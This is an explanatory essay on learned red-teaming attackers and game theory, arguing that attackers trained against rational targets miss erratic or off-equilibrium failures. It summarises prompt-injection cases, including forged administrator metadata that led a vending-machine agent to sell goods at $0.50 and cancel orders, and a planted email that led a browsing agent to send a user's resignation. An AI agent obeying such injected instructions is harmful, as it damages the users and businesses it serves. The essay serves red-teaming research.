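# Why Adversarial Testing Trained against Rational Targets Can Miss the Failures of Irrational Ones

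## What is a learned attacker, and where does it assume a rational target?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. Increasingly, AI systems do this to other AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model of the same name that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI used it to attack an AI agent running a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first tried out messages on a simulated copy of the agent and revised them based on its responses. It then attacked the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in the technical paper on the system, also titled *GPT-Red*, that the attack simply used made-up metadata to make a message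 appear to come from a trusted administrator.

GPT-Red is a learned attacker, a model trained to make other models fail. The system it attacks is called the target. The idea goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model instead of people to write test questions. A chatbot answered the questions, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions from a model with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The rate rose above 40% when Perez and colleagues trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, and rewarded it for questions whose answers the classifier judged offensive.

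Some attackers learn or plan as if the target will always give the best available answer, but real language models don't always do so. Such attackers overlook an irrational target's mistakes only under certain conditions, and those conditions need testing. An attack can fail because the attacker has a wrong model of its target, because it trained on the real target but tried too few things, or because the target fails too rarely or too randomly for the attacker to learn much. Only the first cause involves a mistake about rationality, but in all three cases the target looks safe from the outside.

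### The game

Researchers often treat attacker and target as players in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses a prompt, the target chooses a response, and a separate reward model scores the pair between −1 and 1. The target's payoff is that score, and the attacker's payoff is its negative. In the training runs, the target also loses points for refusing a harmless request, since otherwise it could do well by refusing everything.

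Calling this training zero-sum is a simplification. Wallace and colleagues reward GPT-Red for reaching a stated goal, such as getting a secret access key posted to an outside address. They reward the defending models for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task. A defender that ignores the attack but fails at the task therefore loses reward without the attacker gaining any.

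A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that could come up. A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation, while a mixed strategy draws the action at random with set probabilities. Language models normally pick their words at random, with weighted probabilities, so a target's strategy is in effect mixed.

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the rest. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the target plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker that always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. Always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this target.

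A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players mix the three moves equally. What a player earns on average at equilibrium is the value of the game, here 0. The exploitability of a target's strategy σ is how much more than the value a best-responding attacker can win from it:

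exploitability(σ) = max over α of u(α, σ) − v

Here u(α, σ) is the attacker's average payoff from playing strategy α against σ, and v is the value of the game to the attacker. The rock-heavy target has an exploitability of 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. A target that always played rock would have an exploitability of 1, and one that chose each move with equal probability would have an exploitability of 0.

Exploitability is hard to compute and rather coarse. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the exact calculation barely feasible for one two-player form of poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and out of reach for a form with about 10<sup>160</sup>. In practice, researchers train an attacker and see how much it wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that this gives a lower bound. A successful attack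 proves a weakness, but a better attacker might succeed where one has failed. The measure is coarse because it considers only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

A rational target best-responds to the attacker, as both players do at equilibrium. Off-equilibrium behaviour is anything a target does that equilibrium play would not produce, including its replies in positions that two rational players would never reach. Game theorists also model players who depart from rationality in more systematic ways, such as level-k models, in which players reason about each other only to a limited depth, and quantal response models, in which players make mistakes less often the more those mistakes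 lower their payoff.

A learned attacker can assume a rational target through the opponent it trains against, the replies it predicts when it plans ahead, or the failures it is rewarded for.

### The opponent in training

The simplest opponent is a frozen target, one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the attacker learns. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies simulated robots in contests such as sumo and penalty shootouts. It points out that freezing the target turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. The attacker acts, the target's fixed policy responds, and the game moves to a new state, with or without a reward for the attacker. The target's responses, whether clever or idiotic, are part of how the environment behaves, so reinforcement learning can find which actions earn reward without any theory of why the target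 does what it does. Against the rock-heavy player, such an attacker would learn by trial and error to favour paper. Gleave and colleagues also defend the set-up as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

The attacker can still miss failures. In the run where Perez and colleagues pushed the rate of offensive replies above 40%, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", mostly variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker had settled on one trick that worked. No assumption about the target's rationality limited its questions, since the target was a real, frozen chatbot.

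Co-training, in which attacker and defender train together and adapt to each other, is different because a rational target is the goal of training. Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the target responds safely to every possible prompt, as judged by the reward model. The target can always refuse, and they assume that a refusal scores 0, so at equilibrium the target must average at least 0. If some prompt drew a response that scored below 0, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. They add that holding either player fixed voids the guarantee, and they acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

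During training, though, a co-trained attacker faces opponents that are far from perfect. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) freeze the defender for a set number of steps while the attacker learns, then swap the roles. The attacker earns reward by exploiting the current defender's mistakes, but the defender gradually stops making them, so the attacker's later practice is against whatever weaknesses remain. If this causes trouble, it is likely to be when testers use the finished attacker on a different target that still makes the old mistakes, or makes odd ones that no defender made in training.

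When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a single frozen defender, the attackers did well mainly against that defender and did worse against others.

### The replies in look-ahead

An attacker that plans ahead has to predict how the target will respond. Programs that learn a game by playing themselves, such as the Go program KataGo, predict the opponent's moves with their own network. This is accurate when the opponent is a copy of the program, but otherwise it assumes that the opponent plays as the program would. Wang and colleagues, who trained attackers against KataGo, therefore had the attacker's search use the target's network to predict the target's moves. One version samples moves directly from that network and leaves out the search that the target runs before it moves. Another version simulates that search too, which multiplies the attacker's computation by the size of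 the target's search. A tester may therefore have good reason to use a less accurate model of the target.

A subtler error is to assume that the target will play rationally beyond the planner's horizon. Many planners look only a few moves ahead and then estimate how the game will go from there. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025), earlier methods of this kind for exploiting a known, flawed opponent in large games with hidden information all made this assumption. The paper gives the example of an opponent who always surrenders a few moves after hearing "please let me win". If the planner's horizon ends one move before the surrender and it assumes rational play from there, it will find no benefit in saying the phrase.

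Milec and colleagues also tested a case small enough to check exactly. On a two-by-two Battleships board with a single one-square ship, the opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so a ship placed there always wins. The leading earlier method had a correct model of this opponent, but it won only 25% of the time, the value of the game, when it looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead. It had to look three moves ahead to win every time. Their method keeps using the opponent's known strategy beyond the moves it looks ahead, and it won every time at every depth.

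Attackers built from language models can avoid the problem by running the target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for the company's web-browsing agent that sends each candidate attack to a simulator, which returns a full trace of how the agent would reason and act. In one attack it found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. If the simulated agent matches the deployed one, the attacker doesn't need to assume anything about how rational the target is.

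### The failures that count

Someone also has to decide what to reward the attacker for. Perez and colleagues used a classifier to determine the reward, and they warn that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure. In GPT-Red's training, each practice scenario specifies what the attacker may alter and what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to leak a password, ignores the instruction, and then deletes the user's folder for no reason. An attacker rewarded only for leaking the password gets no reward for the deletion, so its training doesn't encourage it to cause the deletion again.

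The connection with rationality is looser here. Roughly speaking, a target that competently pursues its own payoff loses only what an opponent takes from it, so the opponent's winnings account for most of the target's losses. An irrational target can also do damage that benefits nobody. A test that counts only the attacker's winnings misses that damage, even if the attacker is skilled and models the target accurately. A broader reward would help, but someone must first think of the failure, or at least write a rule general enough to cover it.

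### Systematic and erratic failure

Irrational targets do not all fail in the same way. A systematic failure is a mistake that the target makes reliably whenever the same situation comes up. An erratic failure appears in some runs of the same situation and not in others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by putting each question to one fixed model, usually at least 30 times, and splitting its error into two parts:

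error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter between runs. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the same wrong option in all 30 runs has only bias, while one that keeps changing its answer has high variance. Variance as a share of total error ranges from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where every mistake is inconsistent.

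Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may well score differently, but the results give little reason to expect that scale alone will eliminate erratic failure.

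Randomness by itself is not irrational. The equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors is as unpredictable as a player can be, and the rock-heavy player loses money because it consistently favours rock.

The difference shows up in the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker makes the target fail. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts per case. In one of their comparisons, Wallace and colleagues count a case as a success if at least one attack works. By that standard, a target that fails once in twenty runs may pass when attacked once and fail when attacked fifty times. An attack that finds a systematic failure works again on the next try, so reinforcement learning can learn from it. An attacker with a wrong model of its target may still never try the attack that would expose the failure. Even an attacker that trains on the real target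 can miss erratic failures, because the same attack is rewarded in one run and not in the next.

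## Why does an attacker prepared for a perfect opponent leave mistakes unpunished?

A small game illustrates the problem. The attacker picks A, B or C at the same time as the target picks a, b or x. The table gives the attacker's payoff, and the target's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

| | Target plays a | Target plays b | Target plays x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
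| Attacker plays B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker plays C | −1 | −1 | 5 |

A and B are guesses about whether the target will play a or b. C is a bet that the target will blunder by playing x.

In equilibrium, the attacker plays A and B half the time each, and the target does the same with a and b. Against this target, the attacker averages 0 with A or B and loses 1 with C. The target averages 0 with any of its three moves against this attacker, so neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy. The value of the game is 0.

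Now suppose the target plays x with probability ε and otherwise splits evenly between a and b. The equilibrium attacker averages 0 against each of the three moves, so it earns 0 whatever ε is. An attacker that always plays C earns

5ε − (1 − ε) = 6ε − 1

At ε = 0.3 that comes to 0.8 a round, and the equilibrium attacker gets none of it. It would earn 0 even against a target that always played x, where C would earn 5. A tester therefore could not distinguish the worst possible target from a perfect one by this attacker's winnings alone.

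The equilibrium attacker is guaranteed to average at least the value of the game, but here it never averages more.

Even a best response punishes x only if the target plays it often enough. C earns a positive payoff only when ε is above 1/6. At ε = 0.1, C loses 0.4 a round while A and B earn 0, so the best response earns 0. The target therefore has an exploitability of zero, and is technically playing an equilibrium strategy, even though it blunders one round in ten. x is still a bad move, because an even mix of a and b does just as well against A and B and much better against C. A mistake raises exploitability only if some opponent could profit from it on average.

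How often the target must err before C is worth playing depends on how much the attacker loses when C fails. If C lost c against a and b, instead of 1, it would be worth playing whenever ε exceeded c/(5 + c), which is about 17% when c is 1 and about 2% when c is 0.1. A failed prompt usually uses only a little of a red-teamer's computing time, so rare mistakes are worth chasing. A reward scheme can change this, though. In the game that Liu and colleagues define, the attacker's payoff is the target's score with the sign reversed. Suppose one prompt draws a response scored −1 in 40% of runs and 1 in the other 60%. The attacker averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it does better with a prompt that the target always refuses, which earns 0. The attacker would then learn to avoid a prompt that makes the target fail in two runs out of five.

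### Positions that equilibrium never reaches

When the players take turns, an equilibrium can leave open what the attacker does after the target makes a mistake. Farina and Sandholm give a simple example in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*. One player, here the target, moves first and can end the game at once, which gives the attacker a payoff of −1. If the target continues, the attacker chooses between a move worth 0 and a move worth 5. A rational target ends the game, so the attacker never gets to choose, and either plan can be part of an equilibrium. If the target continues by mistake, an attacker that planned to take the 0 misses out on 5.

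The standard fix for this example is subgame perfection, which requires both players' plans to form an equilibrium within every subgame. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at a position where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. The attacker must then take the 5. Subgame perfection helps much less when players have hidden information, because few positions then start a subgame.

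In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate the problem with a game they call Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards. Player 1 can walk away, or can offer Player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Making the offer can only lose Player 1 money, so at equilibrium Player 1 walks away, whatever Player 2 would guess. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with a standard software package, Player 2's strategy was to guess the ace of spades every time. If Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, that guess wins less than $20 on average, while guessing that the card isn't the ace of spades wins more than $980, as Farina (2024) points out in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out the bad guess, because Player 2 doesn't know which card is on top and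 so no subgame starts at the guess.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand refinement, from 1975, does fix this. It assumes that every player sometimes makes mistakes, so each action has at least some small probability δ. Player 1 therefore sometimes makes the offer, and Player 2's guess affects its average winnings, however small δ is. Player 2 does best to guess "not the ace of spades", which is right 51 times in 52. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a point that the equilibria of these error-prone games approach as δ shrinks to zero, so Player 2 still makes the sensible guess there.

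The way slips are modelled matters because it builds in an assumption about how the opponent goes wrong. Farina and Sandholm analyse a game in which the target should again stop at once. If it carries on by mistake, the attacker can choose a branch worth 0 or a risky one. On the risky branch, the attacker loses 1 if the target now plays well and gains 2 if it errs again. They show that a natural-looking shortcut, setting the same minimum probability for every sequence of moves instead of for each single move, makes the modelled target choose at random after its slip, even as the minimum shrinks to zero. The attacker therefore takes the risky branch for an expected gain of half a point, but loses 1 against a real target that slips once and then recovers.

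An attacker can also leave a mistake unpunished in a position that occurs in equilibrium play. Miltersen and Sørensen describe a version of three-card poker with an ace, a king and a queen. Player 1 holds the ace and checks, making no bet for now. Player 2 holds the queen and bets a dollar as a bluff, which it does a third of the time at equilibrium. Player 1 knows it has the winning card, yet the computed strategy matches the bet instead of raising. A sensible opponent would never match a raise, so raising gains nothing at equilibrium. But some opponents would sometimes match it by mistake, and Player 1 misses out on a dollar each time they would have.

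Selten's refinement doesn't help the attacker in the A/B/C game, because the slips it assumes shrink towards zero and C is worth playing only against a target that plays x more than one time in six. Miltersen and Sørensen cite a general result that supports this. In a two-player game, an equilibrium survives small slips in the choice of whole strategies exactly when neither player is using a dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats. Any target strategy that includes x is dominated, but the attacker's even mix of A and B is not. The refinement therefore rules out the target's use of x and leaves the attacker's mix unchanged. An attacker that prepares only for vanishingly rare errors is ready to punish a slip that has already happened, but it won't take a risk on the chance of one.

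Farina and Sandholm tested how much a refinement of this kind gains, using a version that allows slips by only one player. They compared its strategies with ordinary equilibrium strategies from two commercial solvers, testing both against a series of imperfect opponents. These opponents were the intermediate strategies that a self-play algorithm produced on its way to equilibrium. The refined strategies usually earned more. The gain was tiny in a card game called Goofspiel and much larger in poker, but an ordinary solver's strategy did better against some opponents in liar's dice. Farina and Sandholm call the analysis a first smoke test. Their opponents were also all half-trained equilibrium players, and a language model may make different kinds of mistakes.

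These methods also require someone to write out the whole game. The largest game in that test, the end of a poker hand, had about 21.6 million possible endings, and Farina and Sandholm describe it as the upper limit of what refinement methods could handle. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) later gave an efficient exact algorithm for a refinement in which mistakes that lose more are much rarer than mistakes that lose less. But the algorithm is efficient only relative to the size of the written-out game, and nobody can write out every conversation that an attacker might have with a language model. For red-teaming, the refinements are more useful as an explanation of what goes wrong than as a tool.

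### Mistakes past the planner's horizon

Programs that play large games cannot search to the end either. According to *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), they commonly look ahead a fixed number of moves and then use a trained estimate of the position's value. If that estimate assumes equilibrium play, the calculation leaves out every later mistake, as it did for the Battleships planner described earlier.

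Milec and colleagues keep the short look-ahead but replace the estimate at the end of it. In their method, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit, each player at that point picks a strategy for the rest of the game from a small set, and the program calculates or samples the result of each pairing. To plan against a known opponent, they replace the opponent's set with the strategy it follows, so the program accounts for the opponent's later mistakes.

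They compared this with the leading earlier method in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, two rounds of betting and one shared card. Both methods had a correct model of the opponent. The table shows average winnings.

| Opponent | Earlier method | Adapting Beyond Depth-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only checks or folds in round 1, only bets or calls in round 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| The same, but folds in round 2 if it can only fold or call | 1 | 4.2 |
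| Only bets or calls in round 1, only checks or folds in round 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A variant of the third opponent with a similar change to its folding | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 randomly generated strategies | 2.48 | 2.54 |

Dropping the assumption of rational play more than doubled the winnings against the first two opponents, made no difference against the third, and added only about 2% against random strategies. The gain against random strategies was probably small because they make mistakes throughout the game, so even a planner that looks only a few moves ahead finds many of them. The assumption sharply reduces winnings when the opponent's mistakes come late and follow a pattern.

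The method also worked on a game far too large to solve, a five-by-five Battleships board with more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible histories. Again the opponent shot at the top-left corner last, and the program needed to look only two moves ahead to find that it should put a ship there. Milec and colleagues then made the opponent less predictable by giving it a 5% chance of shooting at that corner. With one sampled continuation per position, the program found the right placement in 83% of 100 trials, and with five samples it found it every time. All of these results require access to the opponent's strategy, which is a strong assumption for a human opponent but a weaker one for a frozen model that testers can run as often as they like.

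Some mistakes can be exploited without risk. Milec and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses, where opening in the centre and opening in a corner both lead to a draw against a perfect player. If a particular opponent is known to answer the corner badly, the corner is the better opening, and a player loses nothing by trying it. Other exploits are gambles, because a move that might beat a weak opponent would lose to a competent one. In such cases the method can use restricted Nash response to hedge against the opponent being strong. C is a gamble of this sort. Someone playing for money has good reason to be wary of it, but a tester has much less, because a failed attack on a test system usually wastes only the attempt.

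### No practice against mistakes

Most learned attackers develop their strategy from the games they play rather than by calculating an equilibrium, so they can leave mistakes unpunished because they have had too little practice against them. In the example where the target should end the game at once, suppose the attacker's training partner carries on by mistake once in 1,000 games. Over 100,000 games, the attacker gets about 100 chances to learn that one move is worth 5 and the other nothing. If the partner improves until it makes this mistake once in 100,000 games, the attacker gets about one chance. Its response to the mistake then depends on what its network carries over from other positions.

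Training usually includes some deliberate randomness, which works a little like Selten's trembles. But the choice of training partners can reduce the number of mistakes an agent encounters. In league training, an agent plays against a pool of its own past versions, and new versions replace the weakest members. As the pool gets stronger, opponents that make obvious mistakes gradually disappear from it.

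Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, tested what happens when such opponents stay in training. They started from AlphaHoldem, a poker program that learns through league play, and added two groups of opponents: hand-written players with fixed faults, such as almost always raising or almost always folding, and a rolling collection of the agent's own past versions, whether strong or weak. They also gave the new agent, AlphaExploitem, a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent.

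In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won roughly 1.0 big blinds a hand (a big blind is the standard unit of betting) from the eight flawed opponents in its training set, while an agent trained only in the league won about 0.5. AlphaExploitem also won more against twelve other flawed opponents that neither agent had faced before. Its play against strong opponents did not suffer, since both agents roughly broke even against an equilibrium player.

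Murgoci and colleagues also calculated the most any attacker could win from each opponent by playing a best response. The table compares some of these maximums with an equilibrium player's winnings, in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent | Equilibrium player wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 95% of the time ("maniac") | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| Picks a legal action at random | 0.66 | 2.38 |
| Always checks or calls | 0.64 | 1.47 |
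| Folds 95% of the time | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Plays only good cards ("nit") | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Mostly bluffs with nothing and holds back with a pair | 0.59 | 3.21 |

Unlike the attacker in the A/B/C game, the equilibrium player does profit from these mistakes. It wins an average of 0.41 a hand across the eight training opponents, about 27% of the average ceiling of 1.53. AlphaExploitem's final figure is 1.10, about 72% of it. The opponent that acts at random has the highest ceiling of the eight. Random play can't be exploited in rock-paper-scissors, but in poker it means folding good hands and raising with bad ones.

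In Kuhn poker, a simpler game with three cards and one round of betting, the equilibrium player wins an average of only about 0.08 chips a hand from the seven flawed training opponents. It wins exactly zero, averaged over both seats, from two of them, the game's versions of the maniac and the nit, although a best response would win 0.25 chips a hand from each. The league-trained agent won about 0.03 chips a hand from the flawed training opponents, while AlphaExploitem won about 0.38.

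Practice against flawed opponents probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings in Leduc fell from 1.10 to 0.54 against the training opponents, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against new ones. They also trained an agent without memory on the same mix of opponents, and it did worse than AlphaExploitem. An agent that cannot remember earlier hands has to play a maniac and a nit the same way, even though what punishes one can be useless against the other. The agent learns from practice how to exploit each kind of mistake, but it needs the earlier hands to recognise which kind it is facing.

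It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger games. Nearly all the hand-written opponents played one fixed strategy, and Murgoci and colleagues warn that writing a good set of such opponents may be harder for full-scale poker. It would probably be harder still for language models, because nobody has listed their possible mistakes.

### What a best response to the real target can find

A tester who cares about only one frozen target can avoid much of this by training the attacker on that target. A true best response exploits the target as much as possible, however irrational the target is. It plays C against a target that plays x 30% of the time, and it wins the full 2.37 against the maniac. The attacker may still play badly in positions that its target never enters, but this does no harm until someone updates the target or uses the attacker against a different one.

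The attacker has to respond to the target's actual behaviour, and a summary of that behaviour can leave out the weakness. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) gives the example of a player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order forever. The player makes each move a third of the time, as at equilibrium, so an attacker that only counts moves finds nothing to exploit, even though one that noticed the order would win every round.

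People's play is similar in some ways. Ganzfried applied statistical tests to 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors from each of 500 people. At the 5% significance level, only 36 used the three moves in clearly unequal proportions, but 210 played sequences that did not look random. A model based on move frequencies would have missed most of these departures from equilibrium.

A best response can also leave every failure unexploited except the most profitable ones. Suppose the A/B/C game has a second blunder, y, and a fourth attack, D, that earns 3 against y and loses 1 against everything else. Suppose also that C loses 1 against y, and that the target plays x and y 30% of the time each. C then earns 5 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.8 a round, and D earns 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2. Both attacks are profitable, but the best response plays C every time, so a tester who watched it would never learn that D works.

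## What do level-k and quantal response models predict that an attacker will miss?

An attacker can best-respond only to a target whose behaviour it knows or can sample. An attacker that plans in advance or practises on a stand-in has to predict how the target will fall short of rationality. In level-k models, players fall short because they reason correctly from a wrong idea of what the other player will do, while in quantal response models they may have the right idea but sometimes choose a worse action anyway. Economists developed both models to explain how people play in experiments, so it is an open question how well either fits a language model.

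### Reasoning a fixed number of steps

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100 and paid whoever came closest to a set fraction of the group's average. When the fraction was two-thirds, the only equilibrium was for everyone to choose 0. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so a rational player won't choose a number above 67. A player who expects rational opponents therefore won't go above two-thirds of 67, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Nobody in Nagel's sessions chose 0. The average first choice was about 37, which made 24 or 25 the best choice. A player who assumed that everyone else was rational would have chosen 0 and almost certainly lost.

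Nagel proposed that people start from 50, the average of a random choice, and then reason for a step or two. One step leads to two-thirds of 50, about 33, and a second leads to about 22. Almost half the choices fell near one of those two numbers, and no more than a tenth reflected three steps or more. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, in papers from 1994 and 1995, found that players reasoned to similar depths in other one-shot games, although some chose the equilibrium strategy.

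Level-k models grew out of this work. A level-0 player acts without thinking about anyone else, in whatever way the modeller specifies. Each higher level best-responds to the level below. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the rule, which in words is

a<sub>k</sub> = the action s that maximises u(s, a<sub>k−1</sub>), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

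Here a<sub>k</sub> is the action of a level-k player and u is the payoff. A level-3 player thus assumes the other player is at exactly level 2 and does not consider lower levels.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, relax that assumption. In their model, a player who takes k steps expects a mixture of players who take fewer. The share of the population at each step follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

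f(k) = e<sup>−τ</sup> τ<sup>k</sup> / k!

A step-k player believes that the share of others at step h, for each h below k, is

g<sub>k</sub>(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

So the player gets the relative numbers of shallower thinkers right but ignores anyone who thinks at least as far ahead as it does. Camerer and colleagues report that a τ of about 1.5 fits data from many games. At that value, 22% of players take no steps of reasoning, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more.

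### Preparing for too clever a target

One of Zhang and Sarkar's games shows how much a player can lose by misjudging the target's depth. Each of two players picks a whole number s from 50 to 70 and earns s. A player who undercuts the other by exactly 2 earns 24 more, and a player who undercuts by exactly 1 earns 8 more. Level 0 picks 70. Level 1 picks 68, which earns 68 + 24 = 92 against level 0. Level 2 picks 66, and so on down in twos. The attacker here is the player trying to predict the other, since the game isn't zero-sum.

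At one equilibrium, both players choose 70, 68, 66, 64 and 62 with probabilities of 1/12, 2/12, 3/12, 4/12 and 2/12, and each scores 70 on average. The table compares that strategy with attackers tuned to targets at a particular level.

| Attacker | Against level 0 (70) | Against level 1 (68) | Against level 2 (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to level 0, picks 68 | 92 | 68 | 68 |
| Tuned to level 1, picks 66 | 66 | 90 | 66 |
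| Tuned to level 2, picks 64 | 64 | 64 | 88 |
| Plays the equilibrium mix | 69.3 | 71.3 | 73.3 |

An attacker tuned to a level-2 target picks 64 and earns 88 if the target is in fact level 2. If the target is level 0, the same choice earns 64, which is 28 less than the 92 it could have earned. An attacker tuned to level 0 that meets a level-2 target loses 20. Assuming a clever target is therefore no safer than assuming a simple one, and in this game the loss from being wrong is slightly larger. The equilibrium attacker avoids the worst results but never does much better than the 70 it could get by always picking 70.

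A cognitive hierarchy attacker chooses against a mix of target types. With τ at 1.5 and level-0 players still picking 70, a step-3 attacker expects 28% of targets to pick 70, 41% to pick 68 and 31% to pick 66. Its best choice is 66, with an expected payoff of about 76, whereas a level-3 attacker would pick 64. The step-3 attacker earns the bonus against targets that pick 68, the most common type, but misses it against those that pick 70 or 66.

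In the A/B/C game from the previous section, an attacker who plays C wins 5 if the target blunders by playing x and loses 1 otherwise. An attacker who reasons more deeply can miss this blunder. Suppose level-0 players choose among their three moves at random. A level-1 attacker expects x a third of the time, so it plays C, which has an expected payoff of 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. A level-1 target, expecting a random attacker, avoids x. A level-2 attacker expects the target to avoid x, so it plays only A or B, neither of which exploits the blunder.

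The deeper attacker still doesn't play C in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5. A step-2 attacker believes that 40% of targets choose at random and 60% avoid x, so it expects x about 13% of the time. C is worth playing only if the target chooses x more than one time in six, which the attacker would expect only if τ were below 1.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Above level 0, the players in these models err only because they expect the wrong thing. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, put the error in the choice itself. In the usual version, called logit, a player facing n possible actions chooses action i with probability

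P(i) = e<sup>λu<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>λu<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>λu<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>λu<sub>n</sub></sup>)

where u<sub>i</sub> is the average payoff from action i and λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player gets closer to a best response. If one of two actions is better by a single point, the player chooses it 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, emphasise, this makes small errors more likely than costly ones.

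The formula describes one player's noisy reply to a strategy that the other player has already fixed. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player replies noisily and correctly expects the others' noisy play, so the strategies form a fixed point, as in a Nash equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues say that this equilibrium keeps accurate beliefs but gives up exact best responses, while their own cognitive hierarchy model does the reverse, except that step 0 players do not best respond either.

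The noisy reply is usually the more useful idea for a tester, since an attacker has no reason to make mistakes on purpose just because its target does.

### Keeping the target's mistakes cheap

Suppose the attacker in the A/B/C game plays C with probability q and divides the rest equally between A and B. The target averages q if it plays a or b, and −5q if it plays x, so the blunder costs it 6q. A target that replies by the logit formula therefore blunders with probability

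P(x) = 1 / (2e<sup>6λq</sup> + 1)

Against the equilibrium attacker, q is 0 and all three of the target's moves are worth the same. The target therefore blunders by playing x a third of the time, however precise it is (whatever its λ).

For other values of q, the attacker earns

q × (6 / (2e<sup>6λq</sup> + 1) − 1)

The table gives the results for a fairly imprecise target, with λ = 0.2.

| Attacker plays C | Target plays x | Attacker earns per round |
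|---|---|---|
| Never (equilibrium) | 33% | 0 |
| 36% of the time | 25% | 0.17 |
| 50% of the time | 22% | 0.15 |
| 76% of the time | 17% | 0 |
| Always | 13% | −0.21 |

If the attacker always plays C, the target's expected loss from blundering is so large that it mostly stops, and the attacker loses about 0.21 a round. Playing C half the time gains the attacker about 0.15 a round, and the best rate is about 36%. The best attacker therefore keeps the expected loss from a blunder small enough that the target keeps blundering. For any λ above about 0.07, the best q is roughly 0.071/λ, and the target blunders about a quarter of the time. The attacker then wins about 0.034/λ a round, so even an ideal attacker wins less from a more precise target.

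An attacker that keeps best-responding to the target's current behaviour will not find this. While x turns up more than one time in six, C is profitable, so the attacker plays C more often, which makes the target blunder less. Play settles when x turns up exactly one time in six. At λ = 0.2, the attacker then plays C 76% of the time and earns nothing, which is no better than if it had ignored the blunder.

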